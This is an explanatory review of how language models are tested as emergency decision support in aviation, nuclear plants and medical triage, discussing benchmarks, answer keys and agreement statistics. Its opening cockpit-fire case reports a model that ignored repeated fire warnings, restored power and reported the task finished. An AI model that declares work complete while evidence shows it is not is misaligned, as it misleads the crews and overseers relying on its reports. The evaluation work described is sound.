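# Testing language models as decision support with expert-written emergency scenarios

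## What an emergency scenario test is and what it can claim

An emergency scenario test presents a described or simulated emergency to a large language model, a program trained on text to write replies. It then compares the model's response with one that experts chose in advance. Hospitals, nuclear plants, emergency managers and flight crews are considering such models as advisers. They cannot wait for real fires and cardiac arrests to find out which models give good advice, so they rely on these tests instead.

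*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of an emergency scenario test. It placed twelve models in a simulated cockpit, and some of its tasks begin with an electrical fire in a Cessna 172S, a single-engine light aeroplane. The manufacturer's handbook tells the crew to cut all electrical power, use the extinguisher, make sure the fire is out, and only then open the vents and restore power. In one run, the model deepseek-v4-pro turned off the master switch, set off the extinguisher and shut down the remaining equipment, but it left the standby battery armed, writing that the battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". The simulated fire therefore kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five more times, and the fire warning was lit each time. It wrongly assumed that the light would stay on until someone reset it, so it opened the vents, restored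 power and reported the job finished.

A scenario is a described or simulated emergency with a starting situation, the information available and a task. A reactor scenario might start with falling pressure in a leaking coolant pipe. In medicine, the scenario is often a vignette, a short written description of one patient, such as someone who is breathless.

The test evaluates a decision-support agent, which is a language model that either advises a person who keeps the authority to act or carries out steps under that person's direction. It often has tools such as document search or instrument readings. Many such agents use retrieval, in which a search program finds the manual passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then follow a document that wasn't in its training data, although the search may return the wrong page and the model may misinterpret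 the right one. Yuan and colleagues gave their models no handbook text or checklist search, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training and on the cockpit information they were given.

### How the four fields test people

All four fields used invented emergencies to test people long before anyone tested a language model, and the tests for models borrow heavily from the earlier tests for people.

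Medicine tests emergency skills with written scenarios and with mannequins. In a written test, an examiner presents a vignette and asks for a diagnosis, a level of urgency or a next step. A high-fidelity mannequin is a computer-run patient that reacts to drugs and inhaled gases roughly as a body would. Trainees question it, examine it and treat it as a team while examiners watch. *Simulation in resuscitation teaching and training, an evidence based practice review* traces the first such mannequin to Abrahamson and Denson in the early 1960s. In *Competency-based simulation assessment of resuscitation skills in emergency medicine postgraduate trainees*, Dagnone, Hall and colleagues (2016) examined 98 trainees from five Canadian centres at three simulated stations, and panels of three emergency physicians marked their performance.

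Reactor operators take the most tightly specified examination of the four. They are licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) requires a written paper, a one-to-one walkthrough of selected tasks, and a simulator test in which up to three applicants work as a control-room crew. A simulator scenario lasts about 60 to 90 minutes. At least one piece of equipment must fail after the crew has started using the emergency procedures (the approved written steps for an abnormal situation), and the failure should affect which strategy the crew chooses.

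Examiners focus most on "critical tasks", the actions on which the safety of the plant and the public depends. Each must have a cue that the action is due, feedback on its effect, a way to succeed with the equipment that still works, and a measurable standard. The NRC gives "start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch" as an example of a bad standard, because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it.

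Disaster agencies hold exercises that differ mainly in how much they move people and equipment. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the main types. In a tabletop exercise, responders talk through a scripted emergency without moving people or equipment. The situation stays fixed in the basic form. In the advanced form, a facilitator delivers prepared messages that change the situation, and the players' earlier decisions carry forward. A functional exercise runs in real time and tests direction and command, usually with the movement of people and equipment simulated. A full-scale exercise can send crews and vehicles to a site. These exercises do not normally produce a score. According to FEMA, evaluators write up strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. Anyone who turns a tabletop exercise into a test for a model therefore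 still has to write the answer key.

Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) rule *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, pilots take proficiency checks as part of a normal crew, and each check is normally valid for six months. For aeroplanes, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* lists manoeuvres such as a rejected take-off, an engine failure during take-off and a landing with one engine out, and encourages the use of simulators for the dangerous ones. Crews handle most failures with a checklist. The CAA's *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2006) recommends a title and a description of the failure, then the few actions pilots must memorise, with conditional steps clearly marked.

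*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) notes that crews in simulator training rarely if ever meet a problem for which no checklist exists, and that the checklists they use there typically work. In the 107 incident reports it examines, crews handled 19 of 22 "textbook" emergencies well. Of the other 85, only 6 went well, and the rest involved some problem with the response or the materials available. Filing such reports is voluntary, so these are not failure rates for flying in general. The contrast is still very large, and a test for models built only from handbook procedures will also leave out emergencies where the checklist is missing or doesn't work.

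### The parts of a test

A scenario test for a model comes down to seven decisions by its designer. The cockpit fire illustrates each of them.

| Component | What the designer decides | In the cockpit fire |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situation | What has gone wrong, and the state of everything else | A Cessna 172S in flight with an electrical fire |
| Information shown | What the model reads at the start and what it must look up | An instruction from the captain; instrument readings only on request |
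| Tools allowed | What the model can consult or operate | Four tools for the cockpit, eight for weather, regulations and similar data |
| Form of answer | A letter, a paragraph, a plan or a series of actions | Switch settings over at most 48 turns, then a signal that the work is complete |
| Answer key | Which response counts as correct | Required end states and safety rules, drawn from the handbook and invisible to the model |
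| Scoring rule | What a partly correct response earns | Success only if the run meets every goal and breaks no safety rule |
| Number of runs | How often the model faces the same task | Three |

The choice of scoring rule can change the result. Putting out the Cessna's fire took seven groups of steps, and deepseek-v4-pro carried out six of them. A marker who counted steps would have given it a good grade. Yuan and colleagues instead use a safety-gated success rate, the share of runs that reach every goal without breaking any safety rule. By that measure, the run failed. A run that breaks a safety rule also fails even if the model later puts the aircraft back in order.

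The answer key is only as good as its source, whether that is a handbook, a panel of experts or a patient's later course. It also has to cover the mistakes a model might make. NRC examiners can add a critical task after a simulator session if a crew creates a danger that nobody foresaw. Yuan and colleagues froze their criteria before the evaluation began, so all the models were scored by the same rules, but a dangerous action that no rule covers could go unpenalized.

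Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The share of tasks that a model completes in all three of three independent runs is called pass^3. If a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task, its pass^3 will be only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Repeating a scenario is no substitute for testing a wider range of emergencies. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* describes a study in which two trained raters scored practising anaesthesiologists in two simulated crises. It estimates that more than 20 scenarios would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences between the doctors. Adding raters would have improved reliability very little. A doctor who manages one crisis well may manage the next one badly, and there is no obvious reason to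 assume that models are more consistent.

An invented case shows how much changing one component can alter what a test measures. A 30-year-old man arrives at an emergency department breathless and wheezing, with hives and low blood pressure, twenty minutes after eating peanuts. The answer key is an injection of adrenaline into the thigh muscle, the standard first treatment for a severe allergic reaction. In the simplest version, the model reads the description of the patient and picks one of four listed treatments, which measures whether it can recognise the right treatment on a list.

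If only the form of the answer changes, so that the test drops the list and asks what to do next, the model has to come up with adrenaline unprompted. If the list stays but the peanuts and the hives are revealed only when the model asks about them, a model that takes the man for an asthmatic will fail because it did not ask, however well it knows the treatment of allergy. If the only change is to add a searchable copy of the hospital's allergy protocol, the test also partly measures search and reading. An antihistamine eases the hives but does not treat the falling blood pressure. If only the scoring rule changes, to give half a mark for an antihistamine, a model that always chooses one scores 50% instead of zero. All of these results could appear in a table under the heading "accuracy on anaphylaxis". None of the versions requires the model to deal with a patient who fails to improve after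 the first injection.

### Five claims

People draw very different conclusions from a good score. Most of these conclusions amount to one of five claims, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before.

1. Knowledge: the model knows the procedure.
2. Choice: the model chooses the right action when someone tells it the facts.
3. Execution: the model carries out the whole procedure as the situation changes.
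4. Assistance: the model makes a human user perform better.
5. Outcome: the model improves what happens in real emergencies.

Medical educators have made similar distinctions for decades. In 1990 the physician George Miller proposed a pyramid of clinical competence with the levels "knows", "knows how", "shows" and "does". *A competency framework for librarians involved in systematic reviews* explains that tests of the lower two levels examine a trainee's knowledge, while tests of the upper two examine behaviour. The pyramid describes a single practitioner, but evaluating an adviser also requires the claim about assistance, because someone else makes the decision.

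The claims are ordered by how much a hospital or plant could conclude from each. A model can satisfy a later claim without satisfying the earlier ones. A printed checklist has no knowledge to test and can still help a crew, and a model with the manual at hand may choose well after failing a closed-book quiz. Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to support a stronger one.

A high score on a knowledge test does not guarantee good performance in a scenario. Yuan and colleagues gave six of their models 1,200 multiple-choice questions on aviation. The models answered 74% to 89% of the questions correctly but succeeded in only 12% to 59% of their cockpit runs. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did about as well on the questions as deepseek-v4-pro, yet it succeeded in 19% of its cockpit runs, compared with 46% for deepseek-v4-pro. A small study suggests that people show a similar gap. *A Scoping Review of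 Assessment Methods Following Undergraduate Clinical Placements* includes a 2001 study in which Rogers and colleagues tested 24 volunteer medical students before and after a month in intensive care. The students' written scores did not track how they performed in simulation.

The burning Cessna scenario shows the gap between choice and execution more clearly. If an examiner had told deepseek-v4-pro that the fire was still burning and asked whether to open the vents, it might well have answered no. In the simulated cockpit, it had to read the warning, treat it as true and go back to look for the step it had missed. A vignette that supplies every relevant fact doesn't test whether a model can do this. Testing that requires an executable simulator, an environment whose state changes in response to the model's actions.

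Even a perfect score in such a simulator would not show whether the model helps people. The captain in *AeroCopilotBench* gives one instruction and then stays silent, so the results cannot show whether a real pilot would have noticed the armed battery, or would have trusted the model and stopped checking. To find out, researchers need to have people work through comparable scenarios with and without the model. Medical researchers already do this for simpler aids. Erdogan, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Development and validation of clinical performance assessment in simulated medical emergencies*, recruited 18 clinicians to develop a scoring scheme for simulated resuscitations, so they could measure whether a tool called the Checklist for Early Recognition and Treatment of Acute Illness improves care.

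Evidence about outcomes has to come from real emergencies, and so far there is little of it. Shams, a doctoral student, reviewed 27 articles and reports in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and found mostly conceptual or simulation-based work. Yuan and colleagues state that their results do not establish that any model is safe in actual flight. Even for experienced people, simulated performance does not always match real performance. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, physicians' diagnostic performance in simulated trauma cases matched their real-world performance only among those with high caseloads.

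## Who writes the scenarios and how the right answer is fixed

Before testing a model on emergencies, designers choose where the scenarios come from and what counts as a correct response. Both choices affect the model's score. Designers take scenarios from practitioners, official manuals, past records or other language models. They take the answer key from a panel of experts, a published guideline, a clause of an approved procedure or the observed outcome.

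### Where the scenarios come from

Practitioners who write from experience tend to write tidy cases. A doctor writing a vignette about appendicitis already knows the diagnosis and will naturally include the findings that lead to it. Writing from the clinician's perspective can also give the answer away. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models judge urgency correctly, reused 45 vignettes from an older study of online symptom checkers. Thirteen described the patient from the clinician's perspective, with phrases such as "presents to the emergency room". That phrase hints that the patient needed an emergency room, so Linzmayer and colleagues replaced it with neutral wording.

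Researchers who convert an official manual into scenarios, as Yuan and colleagues did with the Cessna handbook, get accurate technical detail and a ready-made answer. But a manual mostly covers failures one at a time, and scenarios made from it tend to do the same. They also can't include an emergency that the manual's writers didn't foresee.

Test cases taken from past records are messier than written scenarios. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested a model on raw triage notes from 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. (Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care.) Real records contain few extreme cases. Although Wong and Wong deliberately oversampled the rare categories, only 13 of the 226 patients they could follow up had the most severe kind of clinical course. Records also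 contain only what someone wrote down, and only about events that have already happened.

Researchers may then exclude incomplete records, which makes the test less realistic. Linzmayer and colleagues excluded 68 conversations because they held too little clinical information, including one that read only "infant crying 2 hours". The exclusion is reasonable in a test that needs one urgency level per case, but parents do send such messages, and the right reply is to ask for more information.

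Language models can also draft scenarios for experts to check. DisastQA, a question set for disaster response, mixes human and model drafting. For *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write two versions of a nuclear accident without giving it any plant documents. The accident was a steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks through a broken tube into the water that makes steam for the turbine. The simple version had one broken tube. The harder one added a stuck-open steam valve, a failed relief valve, the loss of instrument air and outside power, and a short-handed crew, so a model can evidently write several faults into one event.

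The model had more trouble keeping the details consistent with each other. Hildebrandt and Arigi point out that two of the pressure settings, 1,865 pounds per square inch for starting emergency injection and 585 for closing the main steam lines, may come from different plant designs. They suspect the model blended documents from several plants.

The expert review in this study covered a different document. The same model went on to write a human reliability analysis of its own scenarios, which identifies where operators could fail and what would make failure more likely. It was supposed to follow a method developed by the NRC, and two experts in that method annotated the result. They found that the model had:

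- skipped required steps, including the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis
- listed cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate operator tasks, although analysts usually treat them as one because each affects the other
- borrowed terms from other methods and used a failure code that this method doesn't contain
- named the "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability

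These are all mistakes about the method. The authors themselves noticed the possible mismatch between plant designs, so the study offers little evidence on whether expert review would catch a physically impossible scenario. The approach is also limited because a model that writes from its training data alone will mostly produce emergencies that people have already described, and it would have an unfair advantage in any test built from its own drafts.

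### Where the answer key comes from

Some studies use a panel of experts to set the right answer. Wong and Wong asked two nurses, each with more than ten years of emergency experience, to assign every patient one of five urgency categories. The nurses worked independently and saw only what was known at the triage desk, and a third senior nurse settled their disagreements. The ChatGPT Health study, which tested OpenAI's health product, used three physicians. Other studies use the category in the patient's record instead. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* did this, but checked the recorded categories by having two emergency physicians re-rate 50 of the cases without seeing the nurses' original decisions.

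Consensus does not establish a single right answer when experts disagree for good reasons. A third nurse can break a tie between two others, but the case remains just as unclear, and a model that chose the outvoted nurse's category scores zero, the same as a model that made a blunder.

**Published guidelines.** Anyone can check an answer key against a published guideline, but the guideline may allow more than one answer. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, which explains the reasoning behind 39 triage cases, begins with a 45-year-old whose left arm went numb twice in one week, for about 15 minutes each time. This may be a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow that often precedes a stroke. The British guideline calls for a specialist assessment within 24 hours. An emergency department would meet that deadline, as would a next-day clinic if there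 is one nearby, so the key accepts both answers.

In the second case, a 58-year-old former smoker has passed red urine once, without pain. Under the guideline, this is possible cancer and the patient should be seen within two weeks, but many doctors would want to see the patient within a day or two, partly because people told to come back in two weeks sometimes don't.

The most precise answer keys are **clauses of an approved procedure**, such as the rules that Yuan and colleagues drew from the Cessna handbook. In *ChatGPT-supported patient triage with voice commands in the emergency department*, a specialist in the triage room set the key by strictly following a standard triage scale and the hospital's own protocols. The researchers also put each hospital's rules into the model's prompt, so agreement with the key partly measures how well ChatGPT applied rules it had just been given. The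 right answer for a patient could also change from one hospital to the next.

A procedure can't serve as the answer key when it doesn't fit the event, or when someone responds well in a way it doesn't cover. For example, Claude listed signs of the leak that appear before the reactor shuts down, and the nuclear reviewers replied that a safety analysis normally credits only the cues named in the emergency procedure. An answer key built on the same principle would give an operator no credit for spotting the leak early.

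**Observed outcomes.** Wong and Wong also scored triage ratings against what happened to the patients afterwards, and the choice of answer key changed how their two versions of the same model compared. One version could look up triage guidelines and past cases. It matched the nurses' consensus on the exact category for 80% of patients, while the plain version did so for 54%. Of the 130 patients who turned out to need substantial treatment or admission, the version with retrieval identified 124, the plain version 122, and the nurses who had originally seen them 117. The plain version also rated more of the mild cases as urgent than the version with retrieval did. The two comparisons differ partly because the outcome key only separated the top three categories from the bottom two.

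An outcome can be good after a bad decision. A nurse who sends a man with crushing chest pain to the slow queue has made a mistake, even if the cause turns out to be a pulled muscle. Outcomes also depend on what doctors do next. Wong and Wong counted admission to hospital as a sign of a serious course, so a cautious doctor who admits a healthy patient makes the case look urgent in retrospect. Ten patients left before a doctor saw them and had no usable outcome.

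### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If the key comes from people, it matters how often those people agree. The raw percentage is misleading because two raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, two doctors sort the same 100 patients into three levels of urgency.

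| | Doctor B: now | Doctor B: today | Doctor B: can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: now | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Doctor A: today | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Doctor A: can wait | 0 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The two doctors agree on 15 + 20 + 45 = 80 of the 100 patients, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each doctor says "now" for 20% of patients, "today" for 30% and "can wait" for 50%. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.38 of the patients. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68.

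Many triage studies use quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two levels four times as much as a disagreement of one. This makes sense clinically, since sending an emergency patient home is much worse than asking them to come in later that day. All the disagreements in the table are between neighbouring levels, so the weighted kappa is higher, about 0.84. But the weighting can make a mediocre model look good. The plain model in Wong and Wong's study had a weighted kappa of 0.80 while choosing the wrong category for nearly half the patients.

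Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the two doctors agree that 94 of the 100 can wait, and each labels a different three of the other six as emergencies. They agree on 94% of patients, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two doctors who so rarely say "emergency" would agree about that often by chance. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts OpenAI's medical test HealthBench for Japan, reports a similar result. A language model drafted the scoring criteria, one physician selected and edited them, and other physicians reviewed the edited set. The reviewers agreed 93.7% of the time, almost always that nothing needed fixing, but kappa was close to zero. Their approval suggests that the edited criteria were acceptable, but doesn't show that independent doctors would have written the same ones.

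A narrow range of cases can raise kappa instead. In *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* and routine ambulance triage, agreement in Poland was a perfect 1.00, but the Polish sample included patients from only two of the colour categories.

With so many things affecting measured agreement, it isn't surprising that results in emergency triage vary widely. According to Wong and Wong, earlier studies reported agreement between language models and human raters from 0.125 to 0.899. Some of this variation comes from the choice of model. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared several models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 real visits, and weighted kappa ranged from 0.176 for the instant version of GPT-5 to 0.467 for DeepSeek.

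The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, however. Wong and Wong's plain model was also a DeepSeek model, tested on real patients and scored by weighted kappa, and it reached 0.801. The two studies used different hospitals, triage scales and answer keys, and Wong and Wong oversampled the rare categories. Kappas from different triage studies therefore can't be compared as if they measured only the model.

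### How far physicians agree about a good reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores a model's replies against lists of criteria rather than a single correct answer. Physicians wrote a list for each of the test's conversations about health, to judge the model's next reply. A criterion might reward the model for telling the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and another model, GPT-4.1, decides which ones the reply meets. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), HealthBench involved 262 physicians and contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

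HealthBench's emergency referral theme, one of seven, tests whether a model recognises an urgent situation and sends the person to the right place without escalating needlessly (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports 482 conversations in the theme. A majority of physicians agreed on the category for 453 of them: 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 were emergencies only under certain conditions. In a conditional case, a good reply either asks for the missing facts or explains which circumstances would call for emergency care. HealthBench can therefore reward a sensible response to missing information, unlike a test with one correct letter per case.

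OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular replies met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these judgements and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. OpenAI's own analysis had put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, about the same as agreement between physicians and the grading model. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, matched the physicians' labels slightly better than the physicians matched one another. A grader can hardly do much better than that when the physicians' labels conflict.

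Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the cause of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference. When the medicine was uncertain but the conversation was complete, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, compared with 13.2% in cases with no uncertainty. A few unusually harsh or lenient doctors were not the cause, since the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. Missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

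Scenario writers can therefore make their experts agree more by filling in the missing facts, but real emergencies start with incomplete information, so a complete scenario is easier than the task it is meant to represent.

A later version, HealthBench Professional (2026), uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 1,135 scoring criteria with the relevant guidelines, using a language model and manual checks. It set aside 150 criteria that weren't about medicine and found that guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. Another 67 concerned matters the guideline didn't cover, and 9 concerned matters on which the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus. The last 28 contradicted the guideline, so a model could lose points by following it.

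### Scoring cases that have no single answer

AcuityBench is the most thorough attempt so far to separate cases that have a right answer from cases that don't. It contains 914 cases from five public datasets: 369 HealthBench conversations, 362 Reddit posts by patients, 78 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study, 60 synthetic messages to doctors, and the 45 symptom-checker vignettes. AcuityBench places each case on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

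For 247 cases, Linzmayer and colleagues carried over the original answer. For the other 667, they recruited 20 emergency physicians and had five of them rate each case independently. A physician could choose one level or two neighbouring ones. The researchers classed a case as ambiguous if the average gap between its ratings exceeded a fixed threshold. This produced 217 ambiguous cases and 450 consensus cases. Adding the 247 carried over brings the consensus total to 697.

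Nearly a third of the cases the panel rated were therefore ambiguous, including 37% of the Reddit posts. None of the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study were classed as ambiguous, but only because the panel never rated them. The panel's agreement across all the cases it rated was 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. Agreement was much higher on the consensus cases, at 0.86, because the researchers selected those cases for agreement.

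Linzmayer and colleagues required an exact match in the 527 consensus cases with one correct level. In the other 170 consensus cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and most models chose one of these 83% to 91% of the time. The ambiguous cases have no correct answer, so the researchers ran each model five times and compared the spread of its answers with the spread of the physicians' votes.

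They tested twelve models in April 2026, in two formats. In one, the model picked an urgency level. In the other, it replied as it would to a user, and GPT-4.1 judged how urgent the reply made the situation sound. The table gives results for five of the models on the 527 clear cases. Over-triage means assigning more urgency than the answer key does, and under-triage means assigning less.

| Model | Picking a level: correct | Over-triage | Under-triage | Free reply: correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
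|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini were almost equally accurate when picking a level, but they erred in opposite directions. Gemini recognised 99% of the emergencies but sent many people to a doctor sooner than they needed. GPT-5-mini raised fewer false alarms but missed more urgent cases. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show it.

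The format mattered even more. All twelve models over-triaged less and under-triaged more in free replies. A typical failed reply to an emergency first suggested calling the doctor or going to urgent care, and mentioned the emergency department only further down. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at picking a level, yet more than a quarter of its free replies conveyed too little urgency. Some of the measured under-triage may come from how the judge, GPT-4.1, labelled the replies. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 132 replies, they agreed only 73% of the time, although neither they nor GPT-4.1 consistently leaned towards lower urgency.

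The models were far too confident on the ambiguous cases. When the researchers pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than half of the answers fell on the same level in 91% of the cases. The physicians' votes were about as concentrated in only 8%. The pooled answers also leaned towards higher urgency.

A model that was confident about the answer had not necessarily misunderstood the problem. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' votes and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. An emergency physician from outside the panel reviewed 20 of the most divided cases and rated the model's explanation at least 4 out of 5 every time, but agreed with its choice in only 10. In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. The physician and the model both recognized that the choice depended on whether the difference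 was new, but the physician chose the emergency department and the model chose monitoring at home. The same physician agreed with the panel's middle rating in only 6 of the 20 cases, so he or she would also have scored poorly against an answer key based on that rating.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) suggests another way to score such cases. A marker would give credit for any course of action that meets the patient's clinical needs, so nobody would have to choose between two safe answers. The marker would record dangerous errors separately so that good marks elsewhere couldn't cancel them out. Someone would still have to decide in advance which errors count as dangerous, and the experts might well disagree about that in the head injury case.

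### Who is missing, and who has an interest

The 20 physicians who rated cases for AcuityBench were all co-authors from the same department at Columbia University in New York, and 17 of them worked in urban emergency departments. Emergency physicians see the patients who turned out to be seriously ill, so a family doctor might well draw the line between "within weeks" and "monitor at home" differently. Linzmayer and colleagues acknowledge that other specialties could shift the thresholds, especially for milder cases. They dropped eight conversations in Spanish or French because they had nobody to rate them.

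The other tests have similar gaps. HealthBench drew on physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), but *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench was written in English and doesn't cover Chinese guidelines. Physicians wrote its criteria, although nurses do the triage in many hospitals. Almost none of the tests involve patients, who have to act on the reply even when it doesn't mention the emergency department until the fourth paragraph. In the nuclear study, the prompt told Claude to play a senior reactor operator, but the paper doesn't mention a real one among its authors or reviewers.

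A developer who writes the test for its own tool can bias the result, even without intending to, by choosing cases that suit the tool or settling on a scoring rule after seeing where it fails. OpenAI sells models, built HealthBench to measure them and made one of them the grader. The choice of grader can change the scores. *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some criteria and stricter on others, and its developers refused to compare their scores with published ones for that reason. AcuityBench comes from a university, but its judge is also GPT-4.1, which is one of the twelve models it tests.

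Developers who test their own system can limit the bias this introduces. Wong and Wong built the retrieval system they tested, but the nurses who set the answer key didn't see the original triage decisions, and the people who classified outcomes didn't see the model's answers. The developers still devised the harm index, which adds five points for sending a critically ill patient to the slow queue, two for sending a seriously ill patient there, and one for rushing a mild case. Their system scored 13.7 points per 100 patients and the hospital's nurses scored 19.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Different weights could have widened or closed this gap.

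Publishing the whole test is a stronger safeguard because outsiders can then check it. OpenAI published all of HealthBench, so Borgohain and Mariathas could measure the disagreement among its physicians, and Linzmayer and colleagues could have a new panel rate its emergency cases again. The new panel reached a consensus on 169 of the 314 conversations that HealthBench's physicians had classed as conditional or non-emergency.

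## Written medical emergencies with a fixed answer

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a widely reported test of this kind, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). It found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. The team released its vignettes, its prompts and the model's replies, and the journal published the reviewers' reports, so outsiders can trace the figure to the cases behind it.

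### How the study worked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and the researchers tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 base scenarios and turned each into two vignettes. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants by switching four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to care such as a lack of transport, and a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

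Three physicians independently set the answer key, using published guidelines and their own judgement, and agreed closely (kappa = 0.90). The key used the same four levels as AcuityBench, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the rest were "edge cases" for which the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The prompt was an exam question written in a patient's voice. It required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and give its confidence as a percentage. The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

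The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct level | Base scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

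ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale and worst at both ends. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest it leaned towards the middle levels, perhaps because its training data contained few extreme cases. It never sent a patient to the emergency department who could have stayed at home.

Laboratory results made a large difference in the mild cases. For a 24-year-old with a sore throat, the model recommended home care in all 16 runs when the vignette included a negative throat test and a normal white cell count. Without those results, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 runs. The answer key listed home care for both versions, although a doctor without the test results would have had less reason to be confident.

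The misleading remark mattered only in edge cases, where the model's answer shifted from its baseline in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), where 1 would mean no effect. The raw totals give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for some cases being easier to shift than others.

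The remark clearly affected the model's answers, but it is less clear that it did harm. Of the 40 shifted answers, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the levels the physicians accepted. In the more urgent clear cases, the model recommended care that was not urgent enough in 20 of 112 responses without a remark and 15 of 112 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Race, sex and obstacles to care also had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important difference between Black and white patients.

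The researchers also found a fault that didn't depend on the choice of letter. ChatGPT can display a banner with a link to a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. For one 27-year-old with such thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results. They then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Across all seven scenarios, the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

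### Two scenarios behind the headline

The 64 emergency responses all come from two base scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four doses from a rescue inhaler have only partly helped. In the other, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes has early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

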